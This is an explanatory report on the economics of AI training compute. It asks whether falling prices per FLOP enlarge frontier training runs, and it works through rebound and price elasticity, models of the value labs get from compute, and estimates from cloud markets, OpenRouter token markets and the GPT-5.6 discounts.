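# What could stop cheaper computation from producing larger frontier AI training runs

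## Cheaper computation, larger training runs and what would count as a break

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During pre-training, chips process trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gradually adjust the parameters to make the network better at predicting the next token. Then, in post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. They increasingly do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters according to the score. A frontier training run, one of the largest of its time, uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months.

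Those chips have become far better value. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The companies that train the largest models, usually called AI labs, responded by buying more chips and training larger models. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource because using it has become cheaper. The effect could stop if chips are scarce, data runs out, labs find better uses for the money, or a law forbids larger runs.

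### Counting the size of a run

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps in it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. Labs often don't disclose the size of their runs, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of models, and its guide to the database, *Estimation*, gives two main methods.

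One method counts the operations from the design of the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when a token passes forward through the network, plus about four when the correction passes back. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

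The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Training OpenAI's ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

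### Rebound, backfire and elasticity

If better chips halve the cost of a computation, a buyer who changes nothing else saves half the money. If the buyer responds by computing more, the extra use offsets some of the saving, which is called the rebound. If it offsets more than the whole saving, economists call this backfire or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal. Backfire doesn't always happen. In an essay on AI spending, Epoch AI points out that more efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs.

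The price elasticity of demand puts a number on the response. It is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, a halving of the price multiplies the quantity by 2 to the power *e*. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $200 million, and halve the price of computation:

| Elasticity | Size of the run afterwards | Spending on the run |
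|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $400 million |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $200 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $141 million |
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million |

When computation gets cheaper, training runs grow if the price elasticity of demand for computation is above 0, but spending on them rises ("backfire") only if the elasticity is above 1. People who invoke Jevons often confuse these two outcomes.

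They also tend to talk about the whole industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the label to AI because computation gets cheaper, usage grows faster and total spending rises. But total spending includes the chips used to answer customers' questions, and it could keep rising for years while the largest training run stayed the same size. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat's *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) is more relevant because it estimates the energy used to train 234 models. That energy grew exponentially over the decade even though chips became more efficient, and they take this as a sign of rebound. The pattern shows that demand outran efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the demand, since the same curve would appear if the labs had just grown richer.

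### Budget, share and price

A simple identity helps to keep the possible causes apart:

FLOP in the largest run = (the lab's compute budget × the share given to that run) ÷ price per FLOP

This is true by definition. Better chips lead to a larger run unless they fail to lower the price the lab pays, or the budget or the share falls. Every obstacle therefore has to affect the price, the budget or the share.

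The price per FLOP follows from a conversion that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to turn FLOP into dollars. Rearranged, it reads:

price per FLOP = hourly price of a chip ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $1.90 and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. Software that raises utilisation lowers this cost, as a cheaper chip does.

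Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a single run that received 2 percent of that would use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price halved, the run would double in size, but if its share of the budget also fell to 1 percent, it would stay the same size.

The 2 percent figure is invented, because labs do not publish the real one. The available evidence is for a related quantity. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that yield released models, took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These percentages cover all of a company's final runs over about a year and leave out the cost of serving users, so the largest run's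 share of the whole budget must be smaller.

### Three things that go by the name of cheaper compute

Cheaper computation most literally means better price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of chips buys. Epoch AI measures this by adding up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2025 the result rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the purchase price of the bare chip. A lab also pays for servers, networking and electricity, which Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) put at roughly a quarter to two fifths of the cost of developing key frontier models,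 so a given percentage cut in chip prices lowers the cost of a run by a smaller percentage. Labs also face different prices. Google's own TPU v6e chip, at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, gives two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 does at market price.

Many labs rent their chips, and for them cheaper compute means a lower price per chip-hour. Rental prices depend on scarcity as well as technology, so they can rise even as chips improve.

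Algorithmic progress reduces the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance, but it doesn't change the price per FLOP. For pre-training, the estimates that Epoch AI considers the best available put the reduction at a factor of about 3 a year, though this is very uncertain. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, matched or beat Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the computation. Combined with the 49 percent from chips, the factor of 3 lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance about 4.5-fold a year. Because algorithmic progress changes the value of a FLOP to the lab rather than its price, it can affect the size of a run only through the budget and the share. It could make runs smaller, since a lab can match last year's model with much less computation, or larger, since a large run would now produce a better model than before and so gives the lab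 more reason to pay for one. Epoch AI expects the second effect to outweigh the first as long as better models keep opening up new kinds of paid work.

### The trends since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Growth factors multiply, so to divide up the credit one has to take logarithms, which add:

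- log 5 = 0.70 for the whole growth of training compute
- log 1.49 = 0.17 for cheaper chips, about 25 percent of the total
- log 3.5 = 0.54 for higher spending per run, about 78 percent

The parts add up to slightly more than the whole because the figures cover different years and rest on different data. The choice of years matters somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that over the longer period since the early 2010s, chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32 percent a year, which would lower the contribution of cheaper chips to about a sixth. The top of the confidence interval for 2023 to 2025 would raise it to nearly a third. Fattorini and colleagues found slower growth in cost, 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Even at that rate, spending accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in compute, which Epoch AI measured at 4.2-fold a year from 2018 on.

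In that older analysis, Epoch AI also split the growth by physical cause. Each year, the chips in the largest runs became 1.41 times as fast, their number grew 1.69-fold and the runs became 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the growth, more chips for 41 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. The 27 percent here is close to the 25 percent above partly by luck, since a chip can become faster without becoming cheaper to use. In both splits, most of the growth came from labs paying to use more chips for longer.

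This accounting does not establish what caused the growth, because cheaper chips may be one of the reasons labs spent more. With an elasticity of exactly 1, a price fall leaves spending unchanged, and cheaper chips are responsible for only the quarter of the growth that this accounting attributes to them. With an elasticity of 2, they would be responsible for half, because part of the extra spending would itself be a response to the lower price. At 0.5 they would be responsible for an eighth, and at 0 for none. Dividing the growth in FLOP by the fall in price (0.70 by 0.17) gives about 4, but this is not an elasticity, because over the same years investors grew keener, revenue rose and people found new uses for the models. Estimates of the elasticity have to separate these influences from the effect of price.

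### Three grades of break

The link between cheaper computation and larger runs can fail to different degrees.

In a *weak break*, a fall in price still makes the largest run bigger, but spending on the run falls. The elasticity is between 0 and 1. If computation per dollar rises by 49 percent in a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the largest run grows by 22 percent and its cost falls by 18 percent. A weak break therefore slows growth in run size but doesn't end it.

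In a *decoupling*, the elasticity is 0. Cheaper chips don't change the size of the largest run, and the lab spends the savings on something else. A binding legal ceiling on FLOP would have this effect, and so would running out of ways to use more computation in training.

In a *contraction*, the largest run gets smaller while computation gets cheaper. This happens when the run's budget (the lab's whole budget times the share) falls faster than the price. If the whole budget stays the same, the price halves and the share drops to a third of what it was, the run shrinks by a third.

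Growth in training runs does not by itself show that cheaper computation is making them larger. The test is to compare a run's size with how large it would have been at the old price. Runs could keep growing after a decoupling because revenue was rising. They could also stop growing in a funding crisis, even though each fall in price still made them larger than they would have been.

Something like a contraction has already happened at one lab. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but the run took a smaller share of it. New post-training techniques could match the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training,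 and developing them on a larger model would have taken more time and more computation for experiments than OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, could spare. OpenAI's training runs then grew again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about twice the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had listed as the largest known run.

GPT-5 was also never the largest run of its time, since Grok 4 was larger and already out. The best models often don't come from the largest runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its computation, while the largest runs grew much faster. In December 2026 the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL, though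 the statement leaves open whether any took more.

This reliance on second-hand figures has been typical since early 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most demanding models. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI marks many closed models from 2025 as speculative and gives no figure for several of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its estimates of FLOP from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about six months of growth at the usual pace. For the least certain entries in its database, the margin of error is a factor of 31 in either direction, or more than two years of growth. The largest run could therefore stop growing for a year before anyone outside the labs could be sure.

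## How a lab's choice of run size responds to price

How much a training run grows when computation gets cheaper depends on how quickly the benefit of extra FLOP diminishes. A simple model makes this precise. It was made for this report as an illustration and is not fitted to any lab's accounts.

Suppose a lab can train a run of any size C, in FLOP, at a price of p dollars per FLOP. V(C) is what the finished model is worth to the lab in dollars. The lab picks the C that makes V(C) − pC as large as possible. It should keep adding FLOP as long as the next one adds more value than it costs, so it stops where

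V′(C) = p

The marginal value, V′(C), is the value that one more FLOP adds. If the price halves, the lab extends the run until the marginal value has halved too. The more slowly marginal value falls as the run grows, the more the lab extends it. If making the run one percent larger lowers its marginal value by k percent, the price elasticity is 1/k.

### Three shapes of value

Suppose that value follows a power of run size, V = A·C^b, with b between 0 and 1. Marginal value is then bA·C^(b−1), and setting it equal to p gives

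C = (bA/p)^(1/(1−b))

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the elasticity of a power function is its exponent. Here it is 1/(1−b), which is always above 1; with b = 0.5, it is 2. Even though returns diminish, so that each extra FLOP adds less than the one before, spending rises whenever the price falls.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives one reason to expect a power function. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output. For many tasks, training a model with ten times the computation also reduces the computation needed to run it at the same performance to roughly a tenth. Together these imply that output is proportional to inference compute multiplied by training compute to the power c, where c is around 1 but very uncertain. If c were 1 and the price of the output never fell, value would grow in proportion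 to the size of the run, so no size would be best and the lab would want the largest run it could get. In practice, extra output lowers its price. If customers' price elasticity is 2, for example, revenue grows only with the square root of output, which reduces b to 0.5. The trade-off between training and inference also tends to hold over only a few orders of magnitude.

If the value of a run is logarithmic in its compute, V = A·ln C, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value. The lab buys compute until its marginal value, A/C, equals its price, p, so C = A/p. The elasticity is exactly 1, and the lab spends A dollars whatever the price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made roughly this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his stylised example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Because returns are logarithmic, spending another $20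 billion on training would improve the model only a little, so the lab might do better to serve more customers or hire engineers.

*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a model's intelligence is roughly the log of the resources behind it, but that the value of intelligence grows super-exponentially. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would be a power function of resources. If it grew faster, marginal value would eventually rise with the size of the run, and only the lab's budget would limit that size. Amodei and Altman can therefore agree on how capability scales with computation and still imply different elasticities, because they differ over what extra capability is worth.

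Value could also approach a ceiling, as in V = Vmax − K·C^(−a), with a above 0. Setting marginal value equal to price now gives

C = (aK/p)^(1/(1+a))

The elasticity is 1/(1+a), which is between 0 and 1. If a = 1, it is 0.5. Cheaper computation still makes the run larger because a little value always remains to be gained, and gaining it now costs less. Some uses of AI clearly have ceilings. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and Amodei says that a smarter chatbot no longer helps the average consumer much, though he doesn't think this holds for AI in general.

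However, the response can get very weak. In the formula above, each doubling of the run shrinks the gap to the ceiling by the same factor. If the gap instead halves with every extra 10²⁶ FLOP, each halving of the price adds 10²⁶ FLOP to the run, whatever its size, so the elasticity falls towards 0 as the run grows.

### Budgets and caps

A lab that wants to spend more than its fixed budget of B dollars buys C = B/p, so the elasticity is 1 whatever the shape of V. If value is approaching a ceiling, the amount the lab wants to spend falls as the price falls. Once that amount is below B, the budget no longer limits the lab, and the elasticity drops to 1/(1+a).

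A FLOP cap, which a law might impose, limits C directly. If the lab would otherwise choose a larger run, the elasticity is 0 and cheaper computation only reduces the cost of training up to the cap. The table shows what a tenfold fall in price would do in each case.

| Value or limit | Elasticity | Size of the run | Spending on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power function, b = 0.5 | 2 | × 100 | × 10 |
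| Logarithm | 1 | × 10 | unchanged |
| Ceiling, a = 1 | 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| Fixed dollar budget | 1 | × 10 | unchanged |
| Binding FLOP cap | 0 | unchanged | × 0.1 |

Diminishing returns and tight budgets can thus stop spending from growing, but cheaper computation still leads to larger runs. The elasticity can reach 0 only if the limit is on FLOP, or on something that a larger run needs and money can't buy.

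Limited training data could stop cheaper computation from producing larger training runs. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and how much output to sell. Better models fetch a higher price, but larger ones cost more to train and run. If data is unlimited and the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the most profitable spending on training grows at most in proportion to FLOP per dollar, so the elasticity of run size with respect to FLOP per dollar is at most 2. But solving the paper's profit formula for large runs gives an elasticity only slightly above 1, much like the logarithmic case above.

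When data is fixed, however, the best model size in Hao and Merrill's theory does not depend on the price of computation. The run stays the same size and its cost falls in proportion to the price, so run size is decoupled from price without any law. This result assumes that parameters and data are perfect complements, so that a larger model trained on the same data is no better. That assumption simplifies the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, in which a larger model still gains something from the same data. If value rises in proportion to the fall in error, the Chinchilla scaling law puts the lab in the ceiling case, with an elasticity of about 0.75 before counting the extra cost of running a larger model. Scarce data would then weaken the response to price without ending it.

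### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of this, adapting a distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which covered methods that need less data. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys better performance, which lets the biggest spenders stay ahead. As performance nears a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up.

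Only the performance effect matters for the largest run, and not every technique produces it, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025). Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's outputs, mostly widens access, but the essay predicts that the innovations in DeepSeek's V3 will improve even the largest models.

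Even an algorithm that works equally well at every scale may not lead to larger runs. Suppose it lets one FLOP do the work of three. Useful computation then costs a third as much, so a lab with elasticity *e* buys 3^*e* times as much of it, but needs only a third as many FLOP for each unit. The number of FLOP in the run is therefore multiplied by 3^(*e*−1). The run triples if the elasticity is 2, stays the same if it is 1, and shrinks by 42 percent if it is 0.5. Better algorithms enlarge the run only if the elasticity is above 1, while cheaper chips enlarge it at any elasticity above 0.

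If labs respond only weakly to price, the largest run could shrink even though cheaper chips alone would enlarge it, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Recent progress has been 49 percent a year for chips and very roughly a factor of 3 a year for algorithms. At those rates, an elasticity of 0.5 would shrink the largest run by about 30 percent a year if nothing else changed. An elasticity of about 0.73 would keep its size constant.

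### Whether AI replaces labour

The Epoch AI essay is mainly about spending, and argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else that people and firms buy, above all labour. This elasticity is the percentage by which buyers' use of AI rises relative to their use of labour when AI gets one percent cheaper relative to labour. If it is above 1, AI is a *gross substitute* for labour and its share of total spending grows as it gets cheaper, while if it is below 1, AI is a *gross complement* and its share shrinks.

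Narayanan and Pace work this out for consumers who choose between AI-produced and human-produced goods. Suppose consumers give the two equal weight, and the price of the AI goods falls from a tenth to a hundredth of the human price. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, AI's share of spending rises from 91 to 99 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls from 24 to 9 percent. No price cut lets AI take over the market unless AI is good enough to replace human work. Narayanan and Pace complain that industry leaders who invoke the Jevons paradox, a claim about price elasticity, are really hinting at this more contentious claim about replacing workers.

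The history of computing gives some support to both possibilities. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, as expected of a gross substitute, but that share then declined. The essay suggests that the market became saturated, because someone who already owns a phone has little use for a second. Spending on AI could follow the same pattern if AI does not advance beyond the level of chatbots. But the essay predicts that AI will automate much of human labour, which receives about 60 percent of US GDP, compared with the 0.6 percent spent on computing hardware at the time. If spending on computation rose to match what employers now pay workers, it would grow a hundredfold.

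The essay presents this as a forecast about what AI will be able to do. It appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's. So far, spending has risen as the argument predicts. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and in November it estimated that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. But as with the growth of training runs, this doesn't show that the lower price caused the increase.

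The argument also doesn't settle how large training runs will be. Cheaper chips could still make the largest run bigger even if AI is a gross complement. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, labs might spend most of the money on running existing models.

### What the model leaves out

The lab in this model has no competitors. Real labs also care about staying ahead of each other, which can make a larger run worth paying for even when it adds little in absolute terms.

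*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the whole economy, has a planner who decides in every period, rather than once, how much computation to put into training and how much into running existing models. Computation used for training yields nothing until later, so the best size for a training run today depends on what the planner expects computation and better models to be worth in the future.

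Amodei says that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a lab has to commit to buying computation before it knows what its revenue will be, and its expectations can be badly wrong. A lab that bought $1 trillion of computation and earned $800 billion would go bankrupt. A lab that underestimates demand makes more profit, but serving its customers leaves less computation for research. Investors face similar uncertainty, so they are likely to prefer funding expansions of perhaps tenfold and checking the returns after each to paying for a thousandfold expansion at once, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A fall in price may therefore take years to lead to larger training runs.

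Finally, the model treats the price as given, which is reasonable for one small buyer but not for all the labs together. If better chips cut the cost of producing computation and every lab orders more, their demand pushes the price back up. With a demand elasticity of *e* and a supply elasticity of *s* (the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by one percent), a small cut in cost lowers the price by *s*/(*s* + *e*) of the cut. If *e* is 2 and *s* is 1, the price falls by a third of the cut. If producers can't expand output at all, the price doesn't fall.

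## Estimates of how elastic demand for computation is

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of the price elasticity of demand for frontier training compute. Economists have instead studied buyers of related goods, mainly companies that rent cloud servers and developers who pay for tokens. Their estimates range from about 0.05 to a little over 1, and a discount in the summer of 2026 suggests an elasticity of nearly 2.

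People who need an elasticity for AI computing as a whole often just assume one. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects the elasticity of demand for inference to be above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which projects how much power AI will use, assumes 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computation costs little compared with what AI services are worth. Cheaper computation raises total spending under Pass's assumption and lowers it under the other.

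### Dividing one trend by another

The crudest substitute for an estimate is the ratio of trends from the first section, about 4, which compares the growth of the largest runs (5-fold a year) with that of computation per dollar (1.49-fold). But part of the growth in runs had nothing to do with price:

ln 5 = *e* × ln 1.49 + growth in demand at an unchanged price

The trends can't determine both the elasticity *e* and how fast runs would have grown without any fall in price. They fit each of the following cases equally well. If *e* is 2, runs would have grown 2.25-fold a year without the fall in price. If it is 1, they would have grown 3.4-fold, and if it is 0, the full 5-fold.

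The ratio also rises when prices fall more slowly, which makes little sense for a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. If runs grew 5-fold a year throughout, the ratio was about 28 before mid-2024, when performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year, and 2.3 in the year after, when performance per dollar doubled. Labs are unlikely to have been twelve times as sensitive to price in the earlier period.

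*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) clearly illustrates the problem with a scenario in which frontier runs grow 2.5-fold a year until 2030. The cost of a FLOP falls by 25 percent a year in the base case and by 10 percent if memory chips stay scarce. The ratio of trends is therefore 3.2 in the base case and 8.7 in the shortage, but the runs are the same size in both, so the price elasticity built into the scenario is 0. The shortage raises only the cost of a frontier run in 2030, from $18 billion to $38 billion.

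Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closest to a direct estimate. To study how easily AI labs can substitute computation for researchers, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each lab and year, they compared computation per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of computation. When computation got one percent cheaper relative to wages, labs used 2.58 percent more of it per employee (standard error 0.34).

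Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of the lab's training compute. Multiplying everything by a third doesn't affect percentage changes, so the 2.58 really describes training compute. But it is an elasticity of substitution between computation and people, so it leaves out how much more research labs do when research gets cheaper. A standard formula in economics combines the two:

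price elasticity = (1 − *s*) × σ + *s* × η

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, *s* is computation's share of the cost of research, and η is the percentage by which a lab expands its research when research gets one percent cheaper. If *s* were 0.75 and η, which nobody has measured, were 1, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 would give a price elasticity of about 1.4.

The estimate of 2.58 also has the same weakness as the ratio of trends. Computation got much cheaper relative to wages in the same years in which labs scaled up for many other reasons, and 27 observations are too few to separate these influences. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu controlled for the size of the training runs, because testing ideas for larger models takes larger experiments. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. But they had set research compute at a fixed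 fraction of training compute, so holding training compute constant left only the number of employees free to vary. This version therefore can't show how much computation labs buy when the price falls. Whitfill and Wu advise caution about both results.

### Cloud servers

Labs rent much of their computation, so the market for cloud servers could provide better evidence. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates from that market while studying a proposal to have cryptocurrency miners do useful calculations. Whether the proposal would save electricity depends on how elastic demand for those calculations is. Hull and Sattath knew of no estimate for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training and running AI models, so they used three studies of virtual machines. These are portions of a cloud company's servers that customers rent by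 the hour.

*Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) gives the oldest of these estimates, an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. It also found that demand for whole servers, sold or rented, was extremely inelastic. The 1.2 is probably too high as a measure of demand for computation in general, because cloud computing was still new in 2013 and companies that moved software from their own machines to Amazon's added to Amazon's sales without necessarily computing more. Frontier labs buy chips or reserve them in bulk for years, which is more like buying servers than renting a virtual machine for an afternoon.

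Newer studies have found lower values. Hull and Sattath report that *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026), by Jin, Peng and Wang, gives average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (2025), by Brand, Castillo, Lohani and Musolff, gives about 0.5 in a setting with ordinary machines and cheaper "spot" machines that the cloud company can take back at short notice.

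At these values, a fall in price would lead customers to compute more but spend less. However, most cloud customers run websites, databases and business software, and their need for computation depends largely on how many users they have. A lab can put almost any amount of computation into a training run and get some benefit from it, so its demand could well be more elastic.

### Tokens, and why one seller's elasticity is too high for the market

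Developers who build software on language models pay by the token, many of them through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models from different companies. OpenRouter publishes prices and usage, which has made it the main source of data on demand for inference.

*State of AI* (2026) compares models on OpenRouter, using data on 100 trillion tokens, and finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This comparison misses much of the effect of price because better models cost more and also attract more users.

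Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing prices for the same model. Anyone may run an open model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, and many companies often sell access to the same one at different prices. The paper uses 32,539 daily observations of such sellers. Controlling only for the date and for the sellers' speed and other technical features, it estimates an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing sellers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred version also accounts for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, and gives 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of this response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the seller automatically, partly by price.

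Although 1.11 is above 1, Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. When one seller cuts its price, it gains customers both from new use and from its rivals. When all sellers cut their prices together, as they would after a fall in the cost of computation, they can't all take customers from each other. If a fraction *d* of each seller's gain comes from rivals, then

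market elasticity = seller's elasticity × (1 − *d*)

For example, suppose that ten equal sellers each have an elasticity of 1.11 and that three quarters of the sales a seller gains by cutting its price come from rivals. A seller that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 11 percent more, but the whole market grows by less than 0.3 percent. If all ten cut their prices by 10 percent, the market grows by about 2.8 percent, which is an elasticity of 0.28. The market's elasticity would exceed 1 only if less than a tenth of each seller's gain came from rivals, which is implausible when the sellers offer the same model on the same website.

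In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University study, Lisk (2026) estimated demand for companies' products using 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. The prices of individual models barely changed, so Lisk combined each company's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value). The average elasticity for these products is 0.78 if the total market, including tokens bought elsewhere, is twice OpenRouter's volume, and about 1.10 if it is 1.5 times. Nobody knows which is closer. A product's average price also falls when its users switch to a cheaper model within it, so some of the measured price changes are changes in what people bought.

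Even 0.78 is the elasticity of a single product. Lisk's equations also imply that if every product on OpenRouter became one percent cheaper, use of the platform would rise by only about 0.1 percent. This is the coefficient on price (0.211) times the share of the market outside OpenRouter (half, by assumption). The figure deserves little weight, because the method removes everything that affects all products in the same week, including a general fall in prices. But it shows how far a seller's elasticity can exceed the market's.

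### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In something close to an experiment, OpenAI offered half off two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. On 30 July it also cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, as announced in its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). With both reductions, customers on OpenRouter paid 60 percent less for Terra and 90 percent less for Luna than before the offer. Average daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026).

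The constant elasticity that would produce each change is ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5, or 1.9, for Terra and ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10, or 1.1, for Luna. Dividing one percentage change by the other would give Luna an elasticity of 14, which is misleading because the changes are so large.

Use of the discounted models might have grown even without the discounts, because all the GPT-5.6 models had come out on 9 July. Use of Sol, the third model in the family, grew 1.11-fold at full price. Dividing the discounted models' growth by Sol's lowers the elasticities slightly. Sol isn't a perfect comparison, because some of its users may have switched to the discounted models.

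The second correction, for usage that moved from other models, matters far more. Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of this gain to other companies' models and the rest to other OpenAI models. But shares add up to 100 percent, so the other models would have lost share even if every extra token had been for new work. OpenAI's other models lost more than a quarter of their combined share, while rival companies' models lost about 6 percent of theirs. Some customers clearly switched, but the shares don't show how many of the extra tokens were for new work. The last row of the table assumes that a quarter were, and that the same would have been true for every other model if it had received the same discount.

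| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Final price cut | 60% | 90% |
| Change in use | × 5.6 | × 13.8 |
| Elasticity without corrections | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Corrected for Sol's growth | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| And if a quarter of the extra use was new | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For the market's elasticity to reach 1, about 37 percent of Terra's extra use and 79 percent of Luna's would have to be new, which seems possible for Terra but unlikely for Luna. Some of the use that looks new on OpenRouter may also come from developers who normally buy directly from OpenAI and switched for the discount.

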